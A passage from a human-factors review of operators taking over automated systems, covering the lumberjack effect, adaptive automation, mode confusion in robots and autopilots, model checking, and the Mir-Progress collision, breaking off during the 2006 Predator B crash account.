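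The other objections are about what the data can support. The experiment was not originally designed to test the lumberjack effect and did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a tradeoff between routine performance and handling failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled failures. The crews' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted trend, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight because the performance measures did not show the same trend.

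Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that defining failure too narrowly limits what a theory can explain, and discussed three aviation incidents that don't fit the narrow definition.

The objection about the valve seems right as a criticism of the experiment, but it also limits where the lumberjack effect applies, because many robot takeovers are more like the valve. If the battery is jammed in its slot, the arm's software has not failed, and its checklist and diagnosis may still be accurate. In the seventh trial of the robot-arm experiment, the software's coordinates and display were both wrong. The jammed battery falls between these cases because the operator keeps the display but has to do the moving, a combination neither experiment tested.

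Some evidence suggests that experience doesn't protect people. In a second experiment that Wickens described, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft too close to a third one. Participants were less successful at resolving conflicts at this first failure, though the drop was much smaller for those who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes. But the experiment didn't include a failure of a less automated aid, so it can't show that more automation made the drop worse.

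Researchers also disagree about whom the existing results describe. According to a commentary on generative AI, *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), researchers have established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators doing bounded tasks. But "trained" overstates the experience of the students in these experiments, who had practised for a few hours. Astronauts and plant crews train for far longer and may also have seen their automation fail before, whereas none of the 18 experiments included automation failures in training.

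So the lumberjack effect is a reasonable default assumption for a robot whose software may be wrong without anyone knowing. There is much less evidence for it when the robot correctly reports an obstacle and has a skilled operator.

### Leaving some of the work to the operator

The obvious way to keep an operator ready to take over is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports in full Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the coloured boxes. It shows which part of the work is worth leaving to people and the drawbacks of doing so.

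Automation helped most in normal operation when it took over implementation, but this also made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. A designer who gives implementation back to the operator therefore loses that everyday benefit in exchange for better recovery from rare failures.

Endsley and Kaber found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. For the stuck battery, the software would list ways to grasp the handle while the operator thought of others. Comparing the two lists takes time, but the result doesn't show that this caused the worse performance.

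One result doesn't fit well with the idea that people should keep the job of choosing. Students had higher situation awareness and lower workload when the computer selected the option, though performance improved only slightly. The only two experiments in the meta-analysis in which awareness rose with automation were both by Endsley and Kaber. Perhaps people who don't have to choose have more attention for the rest of the screen, as in the atmosphere experiment. The result could also be specific to a game in which there is little to understand about why the computer picked one box over another. There is usually a reason for a robot's choice of grasp, and the operator will need to know it later.

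An experiment with a weapons task supports leaving the final step to people. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. In partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The monitoring task measured alertness during normal operation, so this result doesn't show that pilots would have recovered faster from a failure.

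### Giving the task back now and then

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a flight simulation to test a version of Bainbridge's suggestion that operators regularly take manual control. In three thirty-minute sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They were also supposed to notice when the automation missed an engine fault.

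Everyone in one group performed the engine task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the task was automated again. Before this, all the groups had been poor at noticing the automation's failures. Afterwards, this group caught significantly more of them than people whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

The method is attractive because the improvement outlasted the ten minutes, but during that time people had three tasks to do instead of two. The method also did nothing for the first forty minutes, when people were already missing failures, so an operator who takes over early in a shift would get no benefit from manual practice scheduled for later. The experiment measured whether people noticed failures, not how well they controlled anything afterward, although ten minutes of manual practice might help with that too.

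Returns to manual control would probably be more disruptive on a robot than in the engine task. The engine task could change hands at any moment, but a robot arm has to reach a safe position first, which may take a while if it is holding a battery. Each return also requires two handovers, and either can go wrong in the same ways as a takeover after a fault. A team that schedules hourly returns needs to know that the extra handovers cause fewer problems than the operator's better preparation prevents.

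### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during operation, depending on the situation or on how the operator is doing. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributed many of automation's drawbacks to the usual practice of fixing its type and level during design. The same level then has to suit an operator who is alert in the first ten minutes and bored an hour later.

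The 1996 flight experiment included an adaptive group, whose participants got the engine task back for ten minutes only if they had been missing too many failures. This group also improved significantly. These results favor the adaptive version because it interrupts fewer people, leaving out those who are already monitoring well.

It does need a running measure of how well each person is doing. The experimenters could get one easily only because they had planted the failures and could count the misses. An operator supervising a reliable robot may go weeks without a failure to notice. Planting false failures would raise Bainbridge's objection that operators stop trusting a machine that is deliberately made to fail.

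Adaptation can also go in the wrong direction. An operator may miss failures because of boredom or overload, and giving back some work should help with boredom but will make overload worse. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, suggest that a system could gradually remove automation as awareness declines, but that if awareness became critically low, it might have to do the opposite and take over tasks where the operator is likely to make mistakes. The system would then need to estimate roughly how much the operator understands, not just detect that something is wrong. (The second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.)

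### Measuring the operator's attention and awareness

Several recent projects try to supply that information without stopping the work to ask questions. None of the three studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here used its measurements to change a takeover, so none has shown that doing so improves takeovers.

Smith and colleagues came closest to measuring awareness itself. They used six kinds of sensor on 31 people to record eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance and, in two ways, brain activity. The participants spent 24 minutes on a NASA simulation with four simultaneous tasks, one of which was to watch an autopilot and take over the steering when it failed. About every two minutes, the simulation froze and the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. Smith and colleagues then tested whether the sensor data could predict the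 scores.

They tested the statistical model on data it had not seen, using a scale on which 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The model reached 0.36 for the overall score, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. Eye movements and brain activity recorded from the scalp were the most useful signals for predicting projection and the overall score.

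The zero is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a system before a takeover, because comprehension is what people lost in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment. Smith and colleagues would like a display to give alerts for poor perception, a summary for poor comprehension and a forecast for poor projection, but the sensors currently can't detect when the summary is needed. The test may be partly at fault. It has six yes-or-no questions, so a person who guesses every answer will still get about three right, and the scores contain a lot of noise that no sensor could predict.

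The equipment is also far from ready for a control room. Participants wore electrodes on the head, chest and foot, and Smith and colleagues accept that so many sensors may be too intrusive for real operations, though they found that a smaller set could predict about as well. They did all the analysis after the session, using whole trials of one and a half to two and a half minutes and shorter periods within them.

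Eye tracking alone is more practical, but it shows where people look and not why. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool meant to capture the reasons too. It records a person's gaze while they watch videos of two robots doing separate jobs, with three camera views of each robot. The tool then replays some of the moments when the person looked from one view to another, and the person explains what prompted each shift. A language model uses these explanations to label further shifts and write a profile of the person's habits, which the person then checks.

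A designer could use the profile to adjust the robots' behaviour, for instance so that one robot doesn't draw attention while another is doing something risky. Zhou and colleagues found that some gaze patterns were common to the participants while others varied from person to person, which is a reason to calibrate for each operator. But the tool is for use before the robots go into service, and the participants were watching recordings, so they had nothing to take over. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that people may misremember why they looked at something.

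Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tried to raise awareness directly. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. A vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching hazard improved overall awareness compared with screens alone, without increasing workload, and it helped even when the screens were off.

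However, participants rated their own awareness after each trial, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such ratings reflect confidence more than knowledge. Participants wearing the vest may have felt better informed without knowing more. The vehicles also drove themselves for only about ten seconds before the hazards appeared, which is too short for an operator to drift out of the loop. Participants reported the hazards but never took the controls.

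## Why do operators lose track of which layer is in charge?

It can be hard to tell what is controlling a layered robot. The operator may hold the joystick while the reactive layer limits the speed and the sequencing layer waits to start the next step. A label such as "manual" reduces all of this to one word, so an operator can read it correctly and still be wrong about what the robot will do.

Early word processors caused mode errors even though they changed mode only when the user pressed something. Autopilots and robots also change mode on their own, which Woods and Sarter call an indirect mode change. Such a change can result from the system's interpretation of an earlier input, its internal logic or conditions it senses. Woods and Sarter paraphrased one complaint from pilots as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." To keep track of the mode, the operator has to know the rules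 for these changes and notice when something triggers one.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three main sources: misidentifying the current mode, difficulty understanding how the system behaves in it, and difficulty with prediction. These resemble Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An indicator showing the mode's name directly addresses only misidentification.

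### How the layers mislead an operator

A lower layer can block a command for reasons the operator can't see. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes how this happens at doorways with robots at the Idaho National Laboratory. The reactive layer slows the robot near an obstacle so that it stops about two inches away. The door frame leaves the camera's view long before the robot reaches it, so the operator sees the next room and may think the robot is already through. If the robot then stops to avoid hitting the frame, the operator sees clear floor ahead, but the robot won't move. The interface reported that the way was blocked, but the camera picture seemed to contradict it.

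The sequencing layer can also resume work when the operator doesn't expect it. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, describe software for supervising Centaur, a NASA robot with a humanoid upper body on a mobile base. One procedure paused and asked the operator to verify that the base was available for commands. Once the operator confirmed this, the software automatically sent the commands to move the base. An operator who mistook the question for a routine status check would have started the robot moving by answering it.

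A robot can change modes without any command. Bredereke and Lankenau studied Rolland, a powered wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user drives with a joystick. They expected that drivers often wouldn't notice the switch from user control to obstacle avoidance. After the detour, a driver would probably still be holding the joystick in its old position and would be surprised to find the wheelchair heading the wrong way. To prevent this, if the driver hasn't moved the joystick, the software measures its position relative to the direction the wheelchair faced when the detour began, and steers back to the original heading.

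This solves the first problem, but now one joystick position can mean two different directions, depending on whether the wheelchair has just passed an obstacle. Drivers who don't notice the detour will be fine, but those who notice it and try to correct it themselves may have more trouble. The same kind of ambiguity can be far more dangerous in other machines. One lever on a Predator B drone's consoles adjusted the camera in one configuration and could shut off the fuel in another.

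A setting the operator made in one mode can also stay in effect after the robot switches to another. The operator may know which mode the robot is in but have forgotten the setting, as happened at a robot competition in 2002.

### The camera that pointed the wrong way

In the AAAI Robot Rescue Competition, operators at a remote station searched a mock disaster site for mannequins. Yanco and Drury, in *Rescuing Interfaces*, studied three years of the event, filming the operators' screens and the robots. A competitor they call Team B used a wheeled robot with a touch screen, on which the operator could choose between four driving modes:

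- In tele mode, the operator was entirely responsible for the driving.
- In safe mode, the operator drove but the robot prevented collisions.
- In shared mode, the robot steered and avoided obstacles while the operator guided its general direction.
- In auto mode, the robot drove itself.

To look closely at something, the operator normally stopped driving and turned the camera by tapping the edge of the video window. In one run in 2002, he turned the camera to the side. When the robot later had to get out of a tight spot, he put it in shared mode and let it free itself. He then resumed control, forgetting that the camera was still turned, and drove for several minutes with it off-centre. Nothing on the interface showed the camera's angle.

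The period of autonomy probably made the mistake more likely. While the robot was freeing itself, the operator didn't need to think about where the camera pointed, and the angle mattered again only when he started steering by the picture. The picture also looks normal when the camera is turned to the side. The screen made matters worse because its video window was unfinished, so the operator tapped a blank rectangle to turn the camera and watched the result on a separate monitor.

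Tapping the middle of the window would have re-centred the camera, so the problem was easy to fix once the operator knew what was wrong. By the 2003 competition, the developers had moved the video onto the main screen and added indicators for pan, tilt and zoom. They could also have made the camera re-centre itself at every takeover, which would have prevented this mistake but introduced another change that nobody had commanded, perhaps just as the operator was looking at a victim.

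All of this could have happened even if the operator knew which mode the robot was in. Bredereke and Lankenau sort mode confusions into four groups by cause: wrong knowledge of the machine, wrongly leaving out something that matters for safety, failing to observe an event, and failing to track events correctly. A forgotten camera angle fits best in the last group, which includes memory lapses. Neither a brighter mode label nor more training in what the four modes did would have helped.

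Operators also lose track of robots that have no autonomous modes. Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, analysed twelve runs by the top three teams at another competition, RoboCup 2003, where all the robots were teleoperated. They attributed all 52 incidents with bad outcomes to the operator's poor awareness of the robot or its surroundings. Each team had one operator and the robots had no autonomy, which ruled out most of the other categories in their scheme and makes the result less striking. Still, it suggests that modes may not be to blame for every mistake on a robot that has them.

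One of those teams had a movable camera and a display that could show the camera's position relative to the robot's body. The operator pointed the camera at the front wheels to judge their distance from obstacles, and could drive the robot through very tight spaces. Fixing the camera would have prevented Team B's mistake, but it would also have ruled out this technique.

### A robot with three modes

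The mechanisms are easier to see in a simple, hypothetical robot with three modes. In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot directly with a joystick. In guarded mode, the joystick still works, but the robot won't drive into anything. In autonomous mode, the robot carries out its task alone.

| Event | In teleoperation | In guarded mode | In autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator presses "manual" | No change | Switches to teleoperation | Stops and switches to teleoperation |
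| Operator presses "auto" | Switches to autonomous | Switches to autonomous | No change |
| Obstacle comes within a metre | Switches to guarded | No change | Steers round it |
| Operator pushes joystick | Moves | Moves unless blocked | Ignores joystick |
| Operator lets go of joystick | Stops | Switches to autonomous and resumes the task | No change |

The last entry for guarded mode is odd. A designer might have added it because guarded mode was meant for brief corrections, after which the robot should resume its work.

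The operator has a simpler table with only two modes:

| Event | In manual mode | In autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses "manual" | No change | Stops and switches to manual |
| Operator presses "auto" | Switches to autonomous | No change |
| Obstacle comes within a metre | No change | Steers round it |
| Operator pushes joystick | Moves | Ignores joystick |
| Operator lets go of joystick | Stops | No change |

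This is a sensible simplification, and nothing contradicts it as long as the operator practises in an open space. Suppose the robot is working autonomously when the operator takes over near a wall:

| Event | Actual mode | Mode in the operator's table | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "manual" | Teleoperation | Manual | Robot stops |
| Pushes joystick | Teleoperation | Manual | Robot moves |
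| Wall comes within a metre on one side | Guarded | Manual | Robot keeps moving |
| Drives on past the wall | Guarded | Manual | Robot keeps moving |
| Lets go of joystick to read the screen | Autonomous | Manual | Robot drives off |

The two tables start to differ when the robot comes within a metre of the wall, but the operator cannot see this until they let go of the joystick, which could be several minutes later. By then the robot is well past the wall, so the operator is unlikely to connect the wall with what has just happened.

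The operator's table fails because it merges two modes that look alike at the moment but lead to different behaviour later. Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode as a set of possible future behaviours, so two situations count as different modes only if the machine may later behave differently in a way that affects safety. Merging teleoperation and guarded mode would be harmless if every later sequence of events had the same results in both.

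The designer could change the odd rule so that the robot always stops when the operator lets go. This removes the surprise at the end of the sequence, but the operator could still be surprised when the robot, in guarded mode, won't move because something is in its way. The operator's table has no entry for a joystick that doesn't work. A light for guarded mode would help with both problems, but only if the operator looks at it and has learned what the robot does in that mode when they let go.

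### Searching for confusion by computer

Anyone can compare two tables this small by hand. If the robot starts in autonomous mode and the operator knows it, only four combinations of actual and believed mode can occur, and in one of them the robot is autonomous while the operator thinks it's in manual. Real systems have far too many combinations to check by hand, so Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed using a program called a model checker. It runs a description of the machine alongside a description of the operator's mental model, tries every possible order of events, and reports any sequence after which the two disagree.

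Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture that should have made the aircraft level off there. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture, which the new mode replaced. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb with altitude capture still disarmed, so it would not level off at 5,000 feet.

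The only sign that the autopilot was in this vulnerable state was a small window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The captain had noticed the problem but was wrong about its cause. The autopilot had armed and later disarmed itself. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that might have belonged to another aircraft.

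Rushby modelled a pilot who plausibly believed that altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot switches it off. The model checker found the crew's sequence in about a quarter of a second. Other researchers had already found the flaw by hand and suggested a repair, so Rushby added the repair to the model and ran it again. The program found a second surprise, in which telling the aircraft to hold its current altitude also disarmed altitude capture. Fixing that exposed a third surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture while the aircraft was levelling off, the aircraft would level off anyway.

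For simplicity, Rushby dealt with the third surprise by making the autopilot ignore the button during levelling off, and the program then reported no errors. But the same change also keeps the imaginary pilot's belief from changing when the button has no effect, whereas a real pilot who pressed it might well think it had worked. The program compares the two descriptions, so it can't detect a misunderstanding that both leave out.

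Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about altitude capture change at random, which produced many errors. The errors disappeared after Rushby added a light showing whether altitude capture was armed, had the pilot check it before every action, and tested for agreement only after the pilot's actions. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but Rushby considered this unimportant because it would not lead the pilot to misjudge the result of an action. Ignoring mistaken beliefs between actions seems less safe with a robot, which can start moving while the operator is doing nothing. The result also assumes that the pilot never forgets to look at the light.

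Bredereke and Lankenau took the method further by defining mode confusion mathematically. They describe behaviour as a set of pairs (*s*, *X*), where *s* is a sequence of events that has already occurred and *X* is a set of events that the machine may refuse to perform next. Let *P* be the pairs that describe the machine as the user perceives it, and *E* the pairs that fit the user's expectations, with both limited to whatever matters for safety. There is no mode confusion as long as

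*P* ⊆ *E*.

If *P* contains a pair that is not in *E*, the machine has either done something the user thought impossible or blocked something the user relied on being able to do. A blocked joystick command is therefore mode confusion, just as an unexpected movement is.

The condition requires only that the machine's behaviour fall within the user's expectations, which can be looser than the behaviour itself. A user who knows only that the wheelchair will react within a certain time is not confused by any delay inside that limit. This makes the definition more forgiving than earlier methods that required expectations and behaviour to match. But it also means, awkwardly, that a user who thinks the machine might do anything can never be confused. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge part of this problem, noting that keeping several possibilities in mind can overload the user. Their leading recommendation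 is to make the machine's behaviour as predictable as possible.

They then applied the definition to Rolland. By writing down what the user can perceive, they found one problem before running any program. When the wheelchair turns, its back end swings outward and may come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The wheelchair then changes course or brakes, and the user cannot see why. Their remedy was a light that comes on whenever the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back afterwards.

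The model checker also found this problem, along with two they hadn't known about. One arose because people feel the joystick move before they feel the wheelchair respond, which matters little at 6 kilometres per hour. The other was a false belief that the wheels always straighten when the wheelchair stops. A user who believes this might not turn the wheels before setting off and then be unable to get round an obstacle, because the wheelchair needs more room if it starts turning after it is moving.

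After correcting these problems, Bredereke and Lankenau checked every possible sequence, which involved about 100,000 states, and proved that no mode confusion remained. The proof covers only the mental model of Lankenau, who had read the wheelchair's source code. They also removed the false belief about the wheels by refreshing Lankenau's memory, which doesn't help the next user. The method is therefore good at finding specific problems in a design, but the final proof is weak evidence that people who didn't build the wheelchair would avoid mode confusion.

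More recently, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied model checking to vehicles in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*. They looked for two kinds of ambiguity: specifications vague enough that two manufacturers could build systems that behave differently, and systems that don't effectively tell the driver what state they are in. They found 23 transitions that were not fully determined, all due to three major ambiguities in the specification, and 52 that failed at least one test of what the interface showed. Engineers could fix most of these problems in the design before anyone drives the car.

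Researchers disagree about how much of the problem such methods can catch. Bredereke and Lankenau quote Rushby's argument that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. If that's right, comparing tables should find a large share of them. They also report criticism from Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they already have in mind. Such an operator could have the correct table and an accurate display and still miss the change. Training may add to the difficulty. One airline training manager told Woods and Sarter that pilots learned a set of basic modes in training and the rest on the job, which could easily leave them with the two-mode table in the example.

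### When the person and the robot both steer

Mode confusion can lead the operator and the robot to work against each other. In a preliminary experiment at the Idaho laboratory, the robot's shared mode included a routine that automatically tried to free the robot whenever it got stuck. Most participants felt they had a high level of control, but some reported that the robot's actions confused them. Bruemmer and colleagues reviewed the video and saw that the routine could lead to a "fight for control", with the person steering one way and the robot another. They changed the software so that the robot asked permission before trying to free itself.

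The request stops the robot from moving against the operator's wishes and alerts the operator to a mode change they might otherwise have missed. But a stuck robot stays stuck until somebody answers, which matters if the radio link is poor or the operator is busy with another robot.

Despite these conflicts, people generally did better when the robot did most of the steering. Bruemmer and colleagues ran three experiments with novices, two of which compared safe mode with shared mode.

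| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for five objects in 60 seconds | 107 visitors, average age 14 | Safe or shared mode | 2.35 objects found in safe mode, 2.87 in shared |
| Map a maze in 3 minutes | 64 visitors | Video or 3-D map, all in safe mode | No significant difference in area mapped |
| Find three mannequins as a team | 120 people in teams of six | Safe or shared mode | 641 seconds in safe mode, 467 in shared |

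Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues (2004) reported in *I call shotgun!* that novices did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions. The paper appears to describe the first of these experiments, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The second and third experiments also tried to measure confusion. The joystick vibrated when someone kept pushing in a direction the robot had already blocked, and the experimenters counted the vibrations as errors. In the maze, people with the 3-D map made 11.0 errors on average, compared with 14.3 for those with video. Everyone had the same three minutes, so the comparison is fair. The difference makes sense because the map was built from the same information the robot used to decide when to stop, and a door frame doesn't disappear from the map as the robot approaches it.

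The result for shared mode is less convincing. Teams averaged 16.8 errors in shared mode and 25.1 in safe mode, but the safe-mode teams also took much longer. The rates were roughly 2.2 errors a minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode, so most of the difference in totals may reflect the shorter runs. People in shared mode also moved the joystick less, which gave them fewer chances to push the wrong way.

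A vibration is only an indirect sign of confusion, because someone may push toward an obstacle out of carelessness, or may understand that the robot has blocked the way and push anyway to see if it will give. Plum and Shi (2025) raise a similar concern about automated driving in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*. Researchers often use drivers' behaviour to infer how well they understand the automation, and Plum and Shi question how robust such assessments of mode awareness are.

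The experiments' biggest limitation for studying takeovers is that each participant used only one mode. In normal use, the Idaho interface let the operator switch between all four, which Bruemmer and colleagues considered a strength. Tele mode was useful for pushing a door open, and autonomous mode was better when the connection was unreliable. But nobody in these experiments could switch from shared mode back to safe mode after forgetting where the camera was pointing. The results support giving the robot more of the steering, at least for novices indoors, but they don't show how much switching between modes would confuse people. An earlier usability study by the same laboratory had found that shared mode had the greatest potential to confuse and frustrate operators.

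In the team experiment, people also competed with each other. Two people drove, two navigated with a map and two operated the camera. Some drivers came to trust the robot's suggestions over their teammates' and refused to turn when told to, saying it was better to let the robot choose. Others overrode the robot. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a display showing who is in charge may need to include the people as well as the software.

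Rolland reduces the competition by guessing what the driver wants. The software projects the path set by the joystick and checks which side of an obstacle it passes. At a doorway, it uses the path's side of the doorpost to decide whether the driver wants to go through. If the driver steers straight at something, the software treats this as an attempt to approach it and doesn't change the steering. This probably works well when the guess is right. But near the doorpost, a small hand movement can change the guess, and the driver may not realise that the wheelchair has made one.

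### Showing who has which job

The simplest display is a light for each mode that matters, as on Rolland. The Idaho interface went further and explained individual vetoes, using red ovals beside a picture of the robot's wheels to show which directions were blocked. Since people sometimes overlooked the ovals, the joystick also resisted movement in those directions, then vibrated if the operator kept pushing. The operator could therefore feel the explanation as the command failed, when it was most useful.

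Lights and vibrations mostly concern the reactive layer. For the sequencing layer, Schreckenghost and colleagues built a prototype around the electronic procedures that NASA uses to operate spacecraft. Each step, and each instruction within a step, could have one of three settings:

- **Manual:** a person performs the action and tells the software when it is done.
- **Consent:** the software performs the action after a person approves it.
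- **Automated:** the software performs the action as soon as its conditions are met.

Whoever writes a procedure decides which settings are allowed, since some actions always need a person's approval and others lack the sensors needed for automation. Within those limits, the operator can change the settings just before the procedure runs. The display marks the current step, prompts the person when it's their turn, and changes each step's appearance as it starts and finishes. This shows the operator who is in charge of the current step and how far the work has progressed, but it isn't a full record of past events.

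In one demonstration, operators responded to a tripped power switch in a detailed simulation of the International Space Station. They ran the same sixteen-step procedure with every step manual, then with eight steps automated. Both versions worked, and the partly automated one seemed faster because operators didn't have to find the right display before checking each reading. For Centaur, the team wrote sixteen procedures and had tried five by the time they published. They reported from their demonstrations that the software helped operators follow what the robot was doing, but they didn't measure how well operators knew who was responsible for each step.

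Inherited settings could also cause mode confusion. An instruction without its own setting takes the setting of the step that contains it, and a step without one takes the setting of the whole procedure. This saves a lot of typing, but switching a procedure to automated also switches every instruction that inherits its setting from the procedure. The display would need to show the setting that applies to each instruction, even when it is inherited.

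The team was also exploring a way to send several commands at once and queue them for Centaur, which worked with a delay of five to ten seconds. On the space station, people normally confirm that one command has worked before sending the next. A queue saves time, but a person who takes over while commands are still waiting needs to know whether the takeover cancels them.

Marking steps as manual or automated also doesn't cover everything that runs during a step. For the arm in the equipment bay, the step "remove battery" could be manual while the software went on enforcing joint limits. A display organised by function would show both:

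| Function | Who has it now | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm | Operator | Returns to software if operator presses "auto" |
| Enforcing joint limits | Software | Stays on in every mode |
| Starting the next step | Software, paused | Resumes when operator confirms battery is out |
| Pointing the camera | Operator, 40 degrees left | Stays there until someone moves it |

The last column matters most for avoiding surprises because it shows which operator action will make the software resume. A robot with dozens of skills would need a much longer table, and nobody could read it all during an urgent takeover. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of a mode suggests that the display can leave out differences between functions that won't affect the safety of what the robot does later. The camera angle would stay in the table because the operator is about to steer by it.

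## What went wrong when people took over real spacecraft, aircraft and robots?

Investigators and engineers have described three cases in enough detail to distinguish between lost awareness, mode confusion, missing information and poor procedure: a cargo craft that hit the Mir space station in 1997, a drone that crashed in Arizona in 2006, and the robots at a disaster-response competition in 2015. In all three, operators relied on a screen to steer a distant machine. None is a clear example of the out-of-the-loop problem, because the operators were already working with the machine when things went wrong.

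### The cargo craft that hit Mir

Uncrewed Progress craft took supplies to Mir and normally docked automatically, guided by a radar system called Kurs. Mir's crew could dock one by remote control using Toru, a manual backup. Toru sent commands from two hand controllers to the craft's thrusters by radio and showed the crew the view from a camera on the craft. Kurs came from Ukraine, and according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, Russia could no longer afford it, so Russian controllers wanted crews to use Toru instead.

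In earlier Toru dockings, the crew took over when the craft was within 200 metres of the station, according to Stephen Ellis's human-factors analysis, *Collision in Space*. Flight rules said to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than a kilometre out. In March 1997, controllers tried a takeover at 8 kilometres. Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, got no picture on his monitor and had to steer the craft clear using what the crew could see from the windows. The crew guessed that the craft missed the station by 30 to 200 metres.

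Interference from the Kurs radar was one suspected cause of the lost picture, so controllers had the radar turned off for the next test, with Progress M-34 on 25 June. This also left the crew without readings of distance and closing speed.

| Point in the approach | What happened | What the crew could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km away | Tsibliyev took over. The craft was closing at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5.0 | Video only, with no speed reading |
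| Next 15 minutes | He kept Mir centred on the screen and timed his braking by its size against a grid | A poor image of Mir against moving clouds |
| 250 m away, about a minute left | He braked continuously and thrust the craft downward | It was coming in too fast |
| Impact, at about 3 metres per second | The craft hit a solar array and punctured the Spektr module | The flight engineer saw through a window which module it hit |
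| 11 minutes later | The crew closed the hatch to Spektr | They had about 28 minutes from the impact before they would have to leave Mir |

The craft wasn't visible from Mir's windows at the times when a hand-held laser rangefinder would have helped, so Tsibliyev had to judge speed from how quickly the station grew on the screen. The size of a distant object in a camera image is roughly proportional to

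*w* / *R*,

where *w* is its width and *R* is its distance. Suppose the craft had kept a constant speed for the first minute. At the planned 5.0 metres per second it would have been 5,700 metres away, and at 6.5 it would have been 5,610 metres away. Mir would have looked only 1.6% larger in the second case. After five minutes the difference would have been 11%, which is easier to see, but by then there was much less room to brake.

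The camera's field of view was small, so Tsibliyev had to keep turning the craft to hold Mir in view. On the screen, this turning looked much like sideways drift, and firing the thrusters to turn could also add forward speed. Controllers had told him to save fuel for a later inspection flight, which gave him a reason to brake less. Discover reported that the craft was heavier than normal and had lower pressure in its braking thrusters. Tsibliyev allowed for both by braking a little longer, but without a speed reading he couldn't tell whether that was enough.

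He covered the last 250 metres in about a minute, averaging roughly 4 metres per second. A US guideline would have allowed 0.25 metres per second at that distance. The guideline is very conservative, and Ellis thought trained operators could handle the planned speeds, but the comparison shows how late the warning came.

Tsibliyev's last manoeuvres may have made things worse. Simulations after the accident showed that the craft would have missed Mir in many alternative scenarios, including one in which he did nothing. At 250 metres he understood that the craft was moving too fast, but he apparently misjudged where it was going, a failure of projection in Endsley's terms. Controllers on the ground probably couldn't have corrected him, since the collision came shortly before a communications pass began, according to NASA's status report for that day (NASA, 1997).

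Most explanations of the out-of-the-loop problem fit this accident badly, because Tsibliyev had not grown complacent while watching automation. He knew when the takeover would come, and he had been flying the craft himself for about 16 minutes before the collision. Ellis called his control "very much open-loop", which is different from being out of the loop. Tsibliyev was issuing the commands, but he couldn't measure their effect well enough to correct them.

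Loss of skill fits this case better. People considered Tsibliyev one of the best Toru operators, but Mir had no simulator and his last training session had been four months earlier, just before launch. The June approach also aimed at a point about a kilometre behind the station, whereas earlier approaches had usually aimed at the station itself. Ellis thought Tsibliyev may not have had enough recent practice for those conditions.

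When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in simulators on the ground, some missed the docking target and others hit the station. The one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. These results suggest the test would have been hard for anyone, although many of the simulations shifted the craft's centre of mass, which probably made it harder to control than the real one.

The main cause was therefore that the test procedure had removed information Tsibliyev needed. He also took over a craft that was already moving 30% too fast, and he had no instrument that showed this. Fatigue probably made this worse, as he had had two days of rest in four months. The Russian crew's pay also depended partly on completing the planned work.

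### The drone with two meanings for one lever

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The main account is *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to that agency from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The pilot worked at one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control of the aircraft to the camera console.

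Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

| Position | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console runs the camera |
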